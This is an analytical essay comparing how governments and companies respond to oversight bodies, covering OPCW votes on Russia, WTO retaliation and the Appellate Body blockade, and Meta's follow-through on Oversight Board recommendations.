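Allegations of chemical weapons use on the battlefield followed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The treaty forbids using tear gas and other riot control agents in war, mainly because soldiers who smell gas cannot tell which kind it is and may retaliate with something worse. OPCW experts who visited Ukraine found tear gas in samples from the front but did not say which side had used it. Estonia has told the Council that the experts' reports document "systematic use" of riot control agents. In May 2024 the United States accused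 Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and added sanctions. Ukraine is pursuing cases, including one against nine Russian servicemen over at least 14 attacks in the Kharkiv region, according to bigmir)net's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місця у Виконавчій раді ОЗХЗ* (2026).

Russia replies that Ukraine is the offender. It has sent the OPCW about 40 diplomatic notes on the subject in three years, and its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). He says that some in the organisation oppose the visit because it might spoil Ukraine's image as innocent. A visit would at least test the claims, and refusing one would give Russia's complaint more weight.

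The members have not suspended Russia's rights, but they have stopped electing it to the Executive Council. Russia had held a seat since the OPCW began and lost it in November 2023 by a single vote. Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributed the result to the invasion of Ukraine and to violations of the Convention in *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*. Russia has stood every year since and done worse each time.

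| Conference | Votes for Russia | Elected from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 65 (66 needed) | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine |
| November 2024 | 56 | Czechia (128 votes), North Macedonia (86) |
| November 2025 | 51 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine |
| November 2026 | 46 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) |

In the latest vote, on 24 November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council (Ukrinform, *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї*, 2026). Losing an election harms a state less than suspension does. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference and can stand again next year, and the states that voted against it did not have to find that it had broken any rule. But a seat on the Council matters more to Russia than Syria's vote did to Syria, because the Council is where members judge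 one another.

Russian conduct has not improved. In July 2025, after two of these defeats, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine had become more widespread. Realists would have expected this, since a government willing to bear the burdens of that war will not change its tactics for a committee seat. The sanctions over the poisonings were also small compared with those Russia already faced for the war.

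Before the Conference could suspend Russia's rights, the Council would have to make a formal request of Russia. That takes 28 of the Council's 41 votes, and Russia no longer has a seat from which to vote against it. If the 46 states that backed Russia in November all opposed a suspension in the Conference, its supporters would need 92 votes, five more than the Syrian suspension got. By the same calculation, they would have needed 130 in 2023. Russia's declining support has therefore brought suspension closer, though many states that will not elect Russia would probably abstain on punishing it.

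China objects to the whole trend. In 2025 its diplomat Wang Daxue complained of "politicization and division" and of members calling votes where they used to seek consensus (China Daily, 2025). Tarabrin had called Russia's defeat the year before "clear evidence of the crisis" at the OPCW, according to TASS. Their criticism has some merit, because a Council without Russia will find it harder to persuade Russia's friends that its judgements are technical. But relying on consensus had given Russia something close to a veto, and the decisions adopted by vote in 2018, 2020 and 2021 would not have passed that way.

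### Late but willing

Most of the OPCW's work on declared weapons involved states that wanted to get rid of them. Members have declared 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, which together made up some 94 per cent of the total. Inspectors have now verified that all the declared weapons were destroyed.

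Both countries had ten years to finish, and the treaty allowed five more. Ahmet Üzümcü, who became Director-General in 2010, recalled that the final 2012 deadline was approaching and "there was no legal basis to extend it". After debates that Uzumcu (2024) describes as long and sometimes fierce, the Conference adopted the schedule of reports and site visits by 101 votes to 1, with Iran opposed.

The delay had the causes that the capacity view lists. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and the United States, Germany and others helped to pay for its destruction plants. The American government alone spent about $1 billion on one at Shchuchye, in the Urals. The American delay came from a change of method rather than a lack of money. The army burned most of its stockpile and had destroyed nearly 90 per cent by early 2012. Residents near the last two depots, in Colorado and Kentucky, did not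 want incinerators, so Congress ordered the army to develop other methods, and the army had to design and build new plants. The last of them finished its work in July 2023, eleven years late.

This case supports the capacity view better than any other in the OPCW's record. The members made no threats, outside help and regular reporting continued, and the weapons are gone. Penalizing the United States in 2012 would hardly have sped up construction of the Kentucky plant.

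Downs and colleagues would call the obligation shallow, and they would be partly right. In 1985, eight years before governments signed the Convention, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. The weapons were old, some were leaking, and neither army planned to use them. In the formula, b was small from the start. Patience works with a government that already wants what the treaty requires, and it would have achieved nothing with Assad. Being powerful also helps. Nobody knows whether the members would have given a small, unpopular country eleven extra years, and Iran's vote suggests that it doubted they would.

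The OPCW is now short of money, largely because of the United States. Washington has not paid its full contribution for 2026, and a quarter of the organisation's annual budget of €83 million is missing, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of Syria's weapons may also stop. The American government has also halted its separate funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, which Koblentz thinks puts that work at risk. The arrears are not a response to a finding against the United States, but they affect inspections in the same way as a state disabling the body to escape judgement. As at the IAEA, a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of contributions.

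## Trade rulings: authorised retaliation and the blocked appeals court

Syria lost almost nothing beyond its vote at the OPCW, but a government that ignores a WTO ruling can lose hundreds of millions of dollars of trade a year, in an amount set by arbitrators. From 1995 until December 2019, the losing government could delay this penalty but not prevent it. Now it can prevent it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The trade rules and nearly all the members have stayed the same, so comparing the two periods is close to an experiment on how much the last step of an oversight system matters. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was also turning away from the trade rules more generally over the same period.

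### From complaint to retaliation

A dispute that runs its full course goes like this:

1. The complaining government asks for consultations. If 60 days of talks fail, it can ask for a panel. The accused government can block the first request but not the second.
2. The panel has six months to report, or nine in difficult cases.
3. Members adopt the report within 60 days unless one side appeals or all of them object. The Appellate Body had up to 90 days to review the panel's legal reasoning.
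4. The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law. If the two governments cannot agree on how long that is, an arbitrator decides.
5. If the loser says it has complied and the winner disagrees, a compliance panel settles the question, with the original panellists where possible. Either side could appeal against that ruling too.
6. If the loser still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. The loser may dispute the amount, and an arbitrator then fixes it. Nobody can appeal against the arbitrator's figure.

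Retaliation usually means higher tariffs on the losing country's exports. The arbitrator normally caps it at the harm the breach does to the winning country, regardless of how much the losing country gains. If a protected industry gains more than foreign exporters lose, its government can accept the tariffs and keep the measure. The legal duty to comply continues, but Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste point out in *Informing WTO Reform* (2020) that in practice members can "buy their way out of the contract".

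The losing government also owes nothing for past harm, so it gains by delaying. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, calculated that a dispute with an appeal should take at most 19 months. Disputes that began between 1995 and 1999 took 23 months on average, and those between 2007 and 2011 took 28. By a 2007 estimate, losers then needed almost ten more months to comply. A government with an illegal measure worth $100 million a year could therefore expect to gain about $300 million before anyone could penalise it. China kept a discriminatory charge on foreign car parts for about three and a half years after the complaint, and by then its car industry was the second largest in the world.

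### How often losers complied

Most losing parties eventually complied, with estimates ranging from about 80 to 95 per cent. Taylor's *Beyond Retaliation* (2017) cites one study that found 83 per cent compliance in the first decade. Another put the rate between 85 and 95 per cent, "depending on when and how you count non-compliance".

Reich used requests for retaliation as a stand-in for non-compliance, assuming that a winner who was still dissatisfied would act. Panels found at least one violation in 141 disputes between 1995 and 2015, and winners asked to retaliate in 27 of them, a non-compliance rate of 19 per cent. The method can overstate non-compliance because it counts losers that complied soon after the request, and understate it because it misses cases in which the winner had diplomatic reasons not to ask.

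Yildirim (2019), in *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)*, looked for the law, regulation or settlement with which each loser answered an adverse ruling between 1995 and 2016, rather than for requests. Yildirim gives no overall rate, but the dataset has about 160 entries, one for each winner in most disputes, and marks 11 (7 per cent) as non-compliance. Another 16 or so name no implementing measure, and counting them all as failures would raise the figure to 17 per cent, close to Reich's.

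The lower figure is due in large part to Yildirim leaving out "horizontal" disputes, which cut across many industries. Taylor lists eleven disputes in which the winner sought retaliation, and four of them are horizontal, including the one with the largest penalty. Some of the coding is also debatable. Yildirim counts the EU as having complied in a dispute over hormone-treated beef because it passed a new law in 2003, but that law kept the ban on the beef, and the United States went on retaliating for another eight years. Yildirim codes the dispute over American meat labelling rules as non-compliance, although Congress repealed the rules in 2015. Yildirim warns users to expect mistakes. Hoekman and colleagues have the same coding for some of the 623 disputes in their dataset, but they did not calculate a rate from it because it was still being updated.

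Counting every complaint gives the lowest failure rate. Governments had filed 530 by September 2017, and the WTO's status list showed authorised retaliation in six, or about 1 per cent. But more than half of all complaints end before anyone rules on them, and the list records only the latest event in each dispute, so a case settled after ten years of sanctions appears as a settlement. Reich's base is the most useful for judging whether findings have force, because a complaint alone does not oblige a government to change its policy.

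Reich also found that defiance was concentrated in a few places. The United States accounted for about 14 per cent of world imports but was the target of 26 of the 38 retaliation requests. (Several winners can make requests in one dispute.) About a third of the 75 complainants that beat the United States asked to retaliate, compared with one of the 52 that beat a developing country. This fits the realist view that powerful states can defy rulings more easily. China fits that view less well, because nobody had asked to retaliate against it by 2015. It had usually changed its rules, although often only as far as the ruling required.

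Some losing countries used the compliance stage to delay. Compliance panels issued 36 reports up to 2016 and found full compliance in only three. Winners mostly return to a panel when they expect to win again, so these cases don't show that losing countries in general fake compliance. But in 21 of the 33 failures, the second ruling didn't bring compliance either, and the winner had to ask for permission to retaliate.

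### What the threat of retaliation achieved

| Dispute | Loser and winner | Authorised per year | Did the winner retaliate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sales corporations | United States; EU | $4,043 million | Yes, in 2004 | Congress repealed the tax break |
| Meat origin labels | United States; Canada and Mexico | C$1,055 million and $228 million | No | Congress repealed the labels |
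| Upland cotton | United States; Brazil | A sum recalculated each year | No | Washington paid Brazil's cotton sector, and some subsidies stayed |
| Hormone-treated beef | EU; United States and Canada | $116.8 million and C$11.3 million | Yes, from 1999 to 2011 | The ban stayed, and the EU let in more hormone-free beef |
| Online gambling | United States; Antigua and Barbuda | $21 million | No | No settlement by late 2017 |

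The biggest penalty concerned a tax break for American exporters, who could shelter foreign income in subsidiaries called foreign sales corporations. The Appellate Body ruled in February 2000 that this was a banned export subsidy. Congress replaced it within a year with a scheme that kept its main features, which was also ruled illegal. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate by up to $4,043 million a year, their estimate of what the subsidy had been worth in 2000. Penalties are rarely based on the violator's gain in this way, as Downs and colleagues would want.

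The EU aimed its tariffs at products from the home states of influential members of Congress and from states that President George W. Bush needed for re-election. In October 2004 Congress repealed the tax break, but a transition period still gave companies about $4 billion in 2005. The EU prepared to bring its tariffs back, and Congress ended the transition in May 2006, six years after the ruling. Taylor calls this a complete victory for the EU.

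The United States dropped its meat labels without any retaliatory tariffs being imposed. A 2008 American law required shops to say which country beef and pork came from, so meat companies had to keep foreign and domestic animals apart. Many found it easier to buy fewer Canadian and Mexican animals. After the Appellate Body found discrimination in 2012, the Department of Agriculture wrote a new rule that demanded more detail, and a compliance panel found that it made the discrimination worse. By then Canada had published a list of American goods it would put tariffs on, including beef and pork. More than a hundred American businesses lobbied for repeal. Arbitrators decided how much retaliation to allow on 7 December 2015, and Congress repealed the labels later that month.

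The EU gave way much less over beef. It had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU then carried out an assessment and passed the ban again. Taylor finds no evidence that four years of American and Canadian tariffs changed the pace or content of that decision. In 2008 the Appellate Body could not determine whether the new law complied, and it let the sanctions continue. In a settlement the following year, the EU gave American farmers duty-free access for hormone-free beef and the US agreed to phase out its tariffs, but the EU has never lifted the ban.

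Brazil's 2002 complaint about American cotton subsidies, which pushed down the world price, brought it money instead of compliance. The Appellate Body ruled against four programmes in 2005. Washington scrapped one of them, then revived it in 2008. Brazil asked for the right to retaliate by $2.2 billion a year, and the United States offered at most $22.8 million. In 2009 the arbitrators tied the sum to each year's American spending. Above a certain threshold, they allowed Brazil to suspend protection of American intellectual property, such as patents, as well as raise tariffs. That option is attractive to a middle-income country because ignoring an American patent on a medicine makes the medicine cheaper, whereas a tariff on American machinery raises costs for Brazilian factories.

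Brazil never used its right to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers until Congress passed a new farm bill, while it kept subsidising its own growers. It stopped paying in 2013. In October 2014 Brazil gave up its right to retaliate in return for a final $300 million, although some of the subsidies stayed. Brazil had brought the case partly for the sake of African growers, but the settlement gave them nothing. Taylor quotes the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who pointed out that over 10 million people in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali depend on cotton and would go on competing with subsidised American farmers.

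Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with about 100,000 people, had built an online betting industry that served Americans. American law shut it out while allowing some online betting on horse races at home, and in 2005 the Appellate Body found this discriminatory. The United States did not change the law. Arbitrators put Antigua's loss at $21 million a year and accepted that tariffs would not work, because such a small country cannot hurt the American economy by taxing its imports. They let Antigua suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. Antigua planned a website offering American films and music, which American officials described as theft, but never launched it. The United States meanwhile withdrew its original promise to open the gambling market and compensated the other members affected, but Antigua rejected the compensation it was offered. In September 2017, twelve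 years after winning, Antigua was still asking for a settlement.

In the formula r + p × s > b, the tax break and the labels both ended when s fell on people whom Congress listens to. The sums were small for the American economy, so the outcome depended on who would pay. The Byrd Amendment, an American law of 2000, was the opposite case. It gave the proceeds of certain import duties to the companies that had requested those duties. Arbitrators let each winner retaliate by an amount equal to 72 per cent of the payments linked to its own goods, and an economic study that Taylor cites found that keeping the law was worth more than the retaliation cost. Congress repealed it more than two years after the deadline, with a transition so long that American companies were still collecting money in 2016.

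Developing countries can seldom use retaliation effectively. Taylor concludes that they cannot and that none ever has, which goes slightly too far, since by Taylor's own account Mexico imposed duties on American goods over the Byrd payments in 2005. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU over bananas, did not use it, and waited about a decade for lasting relief. Canada and Brazil each won the right to retaliate against the other over subsidies for small passenger jets. Neither used it, and in 2007 both helped write common rules on export credit. The threat of retaliation led to a fair bargain in that case because the two countries could do each other similar damage.

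### Twenty-five years of status reports

A member that loses a dispute must report its progress at the monthly meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, until it complies or settles. The United States lost DS184, a dispute with Japan over duties on hot-rolled steel, in 2001 and was still reporting on it on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Yildirim lists the dispute as settled by a US government notice from 2002. The two sources probably differ because officials recalculated the Japanese duties, but Congress never made the change in law that the rest of the ruling required.

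Other old cases are also on the agenda. In May 2026 the United States also reported on a copyright dispute and the EU on its approvals of genetically modified crops, according to ABS News Service's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026). The copyright report was already on its 135th update by May 2016. No rule sets out what these reports must contain, and Taylor found that many offer little more than an assurance that the government is working on the matter.

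These meetings are a fair test of whether publicity gets governments to comply, and the results were poor. Members made 1,013 statements about the Byrd Amendment and 971 about the EU's banana rules, yet both disputes dragged on for years. Chayes and Chayes might object that this is not the jawboning they had in mind, since nobody at the WTO has the job of answering each excuse and following up. They would be right, but members have left this weakness in place for three decades.

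### Why the United States emptied the appeals court

The Appellate Body had seven seats with four-year terms and needed at least three members to hear a case. Every WTO government must agree to each appointment. The United States blocked new appointments as terms ran out, and in December 2019 membership fell below three.

The United States argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its role by creating rights and duties that governments had never negotiated. At the October 2026 meeting it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. One of its oldest grievances concerns "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on dumped goods, which exporters sell for less abroad than at home. Suppose a product sells for $100 in its home market and the exporter makes two sales to America, at $90 and $110. On average there is no dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treat the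 $10 surplus on the second as zero, which gives a dumping margin of 5 per cent on $200 of sales.

The treaty does not say whether this is allowed. Some panels sided with the United States, but the Appellate Body overruled them every time. In 2012, when the EU and Japan were close to retaliating, the United States gave up most uses of the method but still insisted that the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate. An American official could fairly say that judges had settled a question the negotiators had not agreed on.

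Washington also complains that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines, and the body did meet the basic 60-day limit in only five of its first 64 appeals. Hoekman and colleagues note that panels overran by more, a point the United States has not stressed. They trace the importance of the timetable to the years before 1995, when the United States often punished trading partners on its own authority under Section 301 of its 1974 Trade Act. Other governments accepted strict deadlines and binding rulings in the hope that this would stop.

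On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start choosing new Appellate Body judges. The United States refused, saying it could not accept the body operating during talks on reform. Colombia replied that the treaty obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. Even if the American complaint about zeroing is right, the blockade also affects unrelated disputes, such as those over car batteries and frozen potatoes. It also benefits the United States as the government that winners had most often asked to retaliate against.

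One proposal, which members discussed on 27 October, is to make panel reports final, so that a losing government could no longer block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. But reform of the dispute system was a "footnote" at the ministers' conference in Cameroon in March, according to Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*.

### Appeals into the void

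The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022. Some of the governments that appealed had done so before the Appellate Body stopped working, so not all were trying to avoid a ruling. Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body* cites a later WTO figure of 32 panel rulings by April 2025.

The United States filed another appeal in February 2026, as LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reported. It was against a panel report, circulated on 30 January, that had upheld Chinese complaints about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. The United States announced the appeal on 24 February, the day it blocked new judges for the 95th time, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). China praised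 the panel's "careful and impartial assessment". The United States called the report a missed opportunity to deal with China's own economic practices.

The appeal leaves China with a public finding in its favour, but the United States has no deadline to comply, and China cannot ask for a compliance panel or for permission to retaliate. In the formula, p is now zero and only r remains.

Other governments also avoid rulings this way. Indonesia lost to the EU over restrictions on exports of raw materials and appealed to the blocked court, after declining several offers to send appeals to arbitration. The EU complained about this in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), a record from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. At the same meeting, the EU rejected a panel's findings in another dispute with Indonesia and promised to explain its objections "when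 an appeal instance becomes available", which suggests that it had also left a ruling unresolved.

The old procedure is still running in a third dispute between the same two governments. Indonesia won a ruling, now binding, against EU rules on palm-oil fuel. The EU told members in April 2026 that it had changed the rules to comply, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026). Indonesia had already asked to retaliate. In June the two agreed on the order of the remaining steps, with any appeals going to arbitration, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). Indonesia therefore relied on the system when it won, despite having ignored it when it lost, and the EU may have done much the same.

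Türkiye and China have kept a ruling from taking effect without appealing it. A panel reported on 28 July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. Normally, members would have adopted the report or one side would have appealed by late September, but the two governments have repeatedly asked for more time while they look for a settlement. The WTO will not take up the report before 17 December. This may well end better than an appeal would, because they are still talking. But if the talks fail, either government can still block the report by filing an appeal that the appeals court cannot hear, and the side that did better before the panel has to take that into account when it bargains.

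### The interim arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants promise one another not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body and to accept a binding decision by three arbitrators instead. They rely on an article of the dispute rules that lets governments agree to arbitration. The winner can still go on to a compliance panel and retaliation.

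The 19 founders, counting the EU as one, included China, Brazil, Canada and Australia. Seven more members, including Japan, had joined by the time Pahis published *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024). Non-members can also agree to the same kind of arbitration for a single dispute.

Pahis examined the only two appeals that arbitrators had decided by then, both in 2022. In one, Colombia appealed against a ruling on its duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The other concerned Turkish rules on medicines, which the EU had challenged. Türkiye was not a member of the arrangement, but it agreed to arbitration in that dispute and in another with the EU over European steel restrictions. The EU and Türkiye therefore each had a ruling they might want to enforce and one they might want to escape.

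Both awards came within 90 days, the limit that the Appellate Body often missed. In the fries case the arbitrators also accepted that an unclear rule on dumping can have more than one permissible reading, as the United States had argued for years. Neither change has persuaded the United States to join the arrangement. This may mean that it has objections beyond deadlines and methods of interpretation, or that a government that can already escape rulings has little reason to promise not to.

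Two appeals are little evidence of how well the arrangement works, although its founders partly hoped for a low number. A government that loses a case has less reason to appeal if the appeal will be heard than if appealing blocks the ruling. The arrangement binds only governments that volunteer, and they are probably the ones most likely to have complied anyway. It restores a final appeal for disputes among them but does nothing for a country that wins a case against the United States.

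### Whether compliance has fallen

No study like Reich's seems to exist for the years since 2019, and a simple compliance rate would mislead. Suppose panels rule against ten governments in a year, and eight of them would have complied under the old system. Four now appeal to the blocked court, so the rulings against them never become binding. Two of these would have refused to comply under the old system, and two would have complied reluctantly. The other six comply. The compliance rate for binding rulings rises from 80 to 100 per cent, while the number of governments that change their policy falls from eight to six.

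The number of complaints is a rough sign of whether governments still think the system is worth using. Members filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, believe the possibility of appeals into the void must have played a part. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 10 new disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Six of the 2025 disputes concerned President Trump's tariffs, according to the blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026).

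The blockade cannot explain the whole decline. By Hoekman and colleagues' count, which treats each pair of governments as a separate dispute, disputes had already fallen from an average of 41 a year in the late 1990s to 16 a year between 2005 and 2009, when the Appellate Body was working normally. Many of the early complaints were old quarrels that governments had held back for the new system.

A government that wins a case against an unwilling loser is clearly in a weaker position than it used to be. Before 2019 it could wait, often for years, and end up with a credible threat of retaliation. Such threats persuaded Congress to repeal two laws and to pay Brazil for a third breach, though they were of little use to Antigua. Now a loser outside the interim arrangement can remove the threat by filing an appeal. On the penalty view, we would expect the governments with the most to gain from a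 breach to do this. The American appeal over the Inflation Reduction Act and Indonesia's appeal over raw materials both fit that prediction.

On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on two sets of American duties, one of 25 per cent on nearly all its goods and another of 12.5 per cent over allegations about forced labour. Both follow investigations under Section 301, the law that binding rulings were meant to replace. The United States blocked the request, which it can do only once. If Brazil gets its panel and wins, the United States can appeal to a court that is unable to hear the case, and Brazil would then never reach the stage at which it once collected $300 million for its cotton farmers.

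## Platform oversight: public replies in place of penalties

A government that wins a WTO case against the United States may now have a public ruling but no way to enforce it. Meta's Oversight Board has worked in much the same way from the start. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but need not follow them, and the Board cannot penalise Meta for rejecting one. The Board is therefore a good test of whether publicity alone can secure compliance. European law recently added another test by letting users take disputes with platforms to independent bodies whose decisions are not binding.

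### How the Board works

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Board in 2018, while facing criticism over the misuse of personal data and the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. The Board picked its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members include academics, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Users can take a case to the Board after appealing to the company, and Meta can refer cases itself. Members compare Meta's decision with its published rules and with international human rights law, then decide whether the post stays up.

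The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, so the Board's influence depends on its recommendations, which ask Meta to change a rule or a process for everybody. Meta has 60 days to answer each recommendation publicly. The Board grades the answer on whether it covers every part of the recommendation, gives a timetable and commits Meta to action, according to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*.

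Meta has kept its promise to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on single posts, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, this is weak evidence of the Board's influence, because one post is worth almost nothing to a company with billions of users. In the formula r + p × s > b, Meta's gain from ignoring such a ruling (b) is close to zero. Meta can gain much more by ignoring a recommendation, and the Board cannot impose a penalty (s), so it has to rely on the harm from bad publicity (r) or persuade Meta that the change is in its own interest.

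Meta also funds the Board, through a trust. According to the Oversight Board, Meta put in $130 million in 2019, later promised another $150 million, and cannot take the money back. Accounts of the next round differ. The annual report describes a $30 million top-up in 2024 to keep the Board running through 2027, while Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, describes at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 a co-chair announced funding through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). According to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), the newsletter Platformer put the new sum at $13 million and reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding earlier in the year and might end it after 2028.

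Meta cannot punish the Board for a ruling by taking back what it has paid into the trust, but it could still lose interest and let the trust run down, leaving the Board short of money. American arrears have similarly left the OPCW short of money without any dispute over a finding.

### One record, several rates

Depending on what counts as success, Meta follows between 19 and 80 per cent of the Board's recommendations.

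| What counts as success | Recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta promised to carry it out or to explore whether it could (December 2025) | About 261 of 326 | 80% |
| The Board's headline: done, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 317 in all | 74% |
| The same categories, added up from the Board's own table (August 2025) | 243 of 315 | 77% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did it, fully or partly | 107 of 315 | 34% |
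| Published evidence shows that Meta did it fully | 60 of 315 | 19% |

The 80 per cent figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. It measures promises, and a promise to explore whether something is feasible commits the company to very little. The Board's headline figure is stricter but still generous, because it includes 89 recommendations on which Meta has reported progress and 47 that Meta says it has dealt with, without publishing evidence. The five-year review omits these qualifications and says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The co-chairs write in the annual report that their method requires Meta to prove what it has done, but only about a third of the recommendations meet that standard.

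Counting only a third of the recommendations as carried out may be too harsh. Some of the 47 unproven changes are probably real, because outsiders cannot see a new instruction to moderators. Another 89 recommendations are still in progress, and there is published evidence of change for 107 of the remaining 226, or 47 per cent. Meta turned down or changed 72 recommendations, 23 per cent of the total. It declined 34 at once and 12 after studying them, and it left out or reworded parts of the other 26. In some early cases Meta answered a point close to the one the Board had made and treated the matter as settled.

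The Board's figures are slightly inconsistent. The table adds up to 315 recommendations, not 317, and to a rate of 77 per cent, not 74. The table omits the tracking page's category for recommendations still awaiting Meta's first response, and two of those would account for the difference in the total. They would not account for the difference in the rate, since 243 out of 317 is still 77 per cent. The table dates from 18 August 2025 and the headline rate has no date, so the Board may have calculated the 74 per cent earlier.

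In its recent replies, Meta still promises changes readily and completes them slowly. Its *Oversight Board recommendations* table, last updated on 7 August 2026, lists 24 recommendations that Meta first answered this year. Meta refused two, said it was already doing four and assessing three, and promised to carry out four in full and eleven in part. It had finished three by the time of that update.

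### What Meta calls complete

The Board often includes a test in a recommendation for judging whether Meta has met it, but Meta does not always use the test. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users to the new tool within three weeks of applying. As the test, it asked for a list of those users and how long each had waited, showing that at least 75 per cent were admitted on time. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share such a list, citing privacy, described a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete.

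The Board also asked whether the new tool was an adequate replacement. It would count the tool as adequate if at least 75 per cent of researchers surveyed said they could reasonably carry on their work. In its update, Meta mentioned feedback and a log of improvements but no survey, and it closed that recommendation too. On misinformation about health emergencies, the Board wanted Meta's enforcement report to include a separate section on removals requested by governments. Meta pointed to its existing reports and case studies, and said it would provide no further updates.

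Each reply describes some real work, and Meta labels all three recommendations as implemented "in part". But Meta, the party under scrutiny, has replaced a recommendation that had a measurable test with one that has none. A WTO member that wins a dispute and doubts that the loser has complied can ask for another panel, whereas the Board can only record its disagreement in its own tracker.

### Requests Meta accepted and requests it refused

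In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with beatings in a speech he streamed on Facebook. Meta judged that the video broke its rules but left it up as newsworthy. On 29 June the Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as it had to. Cambodia's government responded by banning the Board's members from the country. In late August Meta declined to suspend the accounts, saying this would not fit its normal rules for penalising users.

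The national election took place on 23 July, 24 days after the ruling. Meta replied within its 60-day deadline, but by then Hun Sen had passed the premiership to his son and the recommendation no longer mattered. A two-month deadline for replies works better for rule changes than for emergencies.

The Board did better with cross-check, a programme that a whistleblower revealed in 2021. It gave extra review to posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users before Meta removed them, and harmful posts could stay up for weeks while they waited in the queue. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least partly, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. Meta later told the Board that for 90 per cent of the tasks in the queue, the time to a decision had fallen by 96 per cent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.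 But it refused to name publicly the politicians and businesses on the list, so users still cannot check who gets special treatment.

Meta also accepted the idea of labelling AI content. The Board recommended labels in a case about an altered video of President Biden, and Meta began to apply them in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content and clicked on the labels of 6 million. Some users therefore noticed the labels, but the clicks don't measure whether the labels changed what anyone believed.

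In May 2026 Meta answered seven recommendations from the Oversight Board on AI content and agreed to none in full. It accepted three in part, was assessing two and said it already did another. It refused to write a separate rule for AI-generated content. By September the Board had called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

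The largest test came in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Meta began allowing users to call gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning for less serious violations. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", Dawn reported. It also made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

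One of the Board's recommendations asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people and to report back every six months. Another asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta answered on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both. More than 13 months later its table still gave the same answer, even though deleting one word is clearly feasible. Meta had changed its rules overnight without asking the Board, and the Board's objections remain pending. Meta did consult the Board before expanding Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced the American fact-checkers, to other countries.

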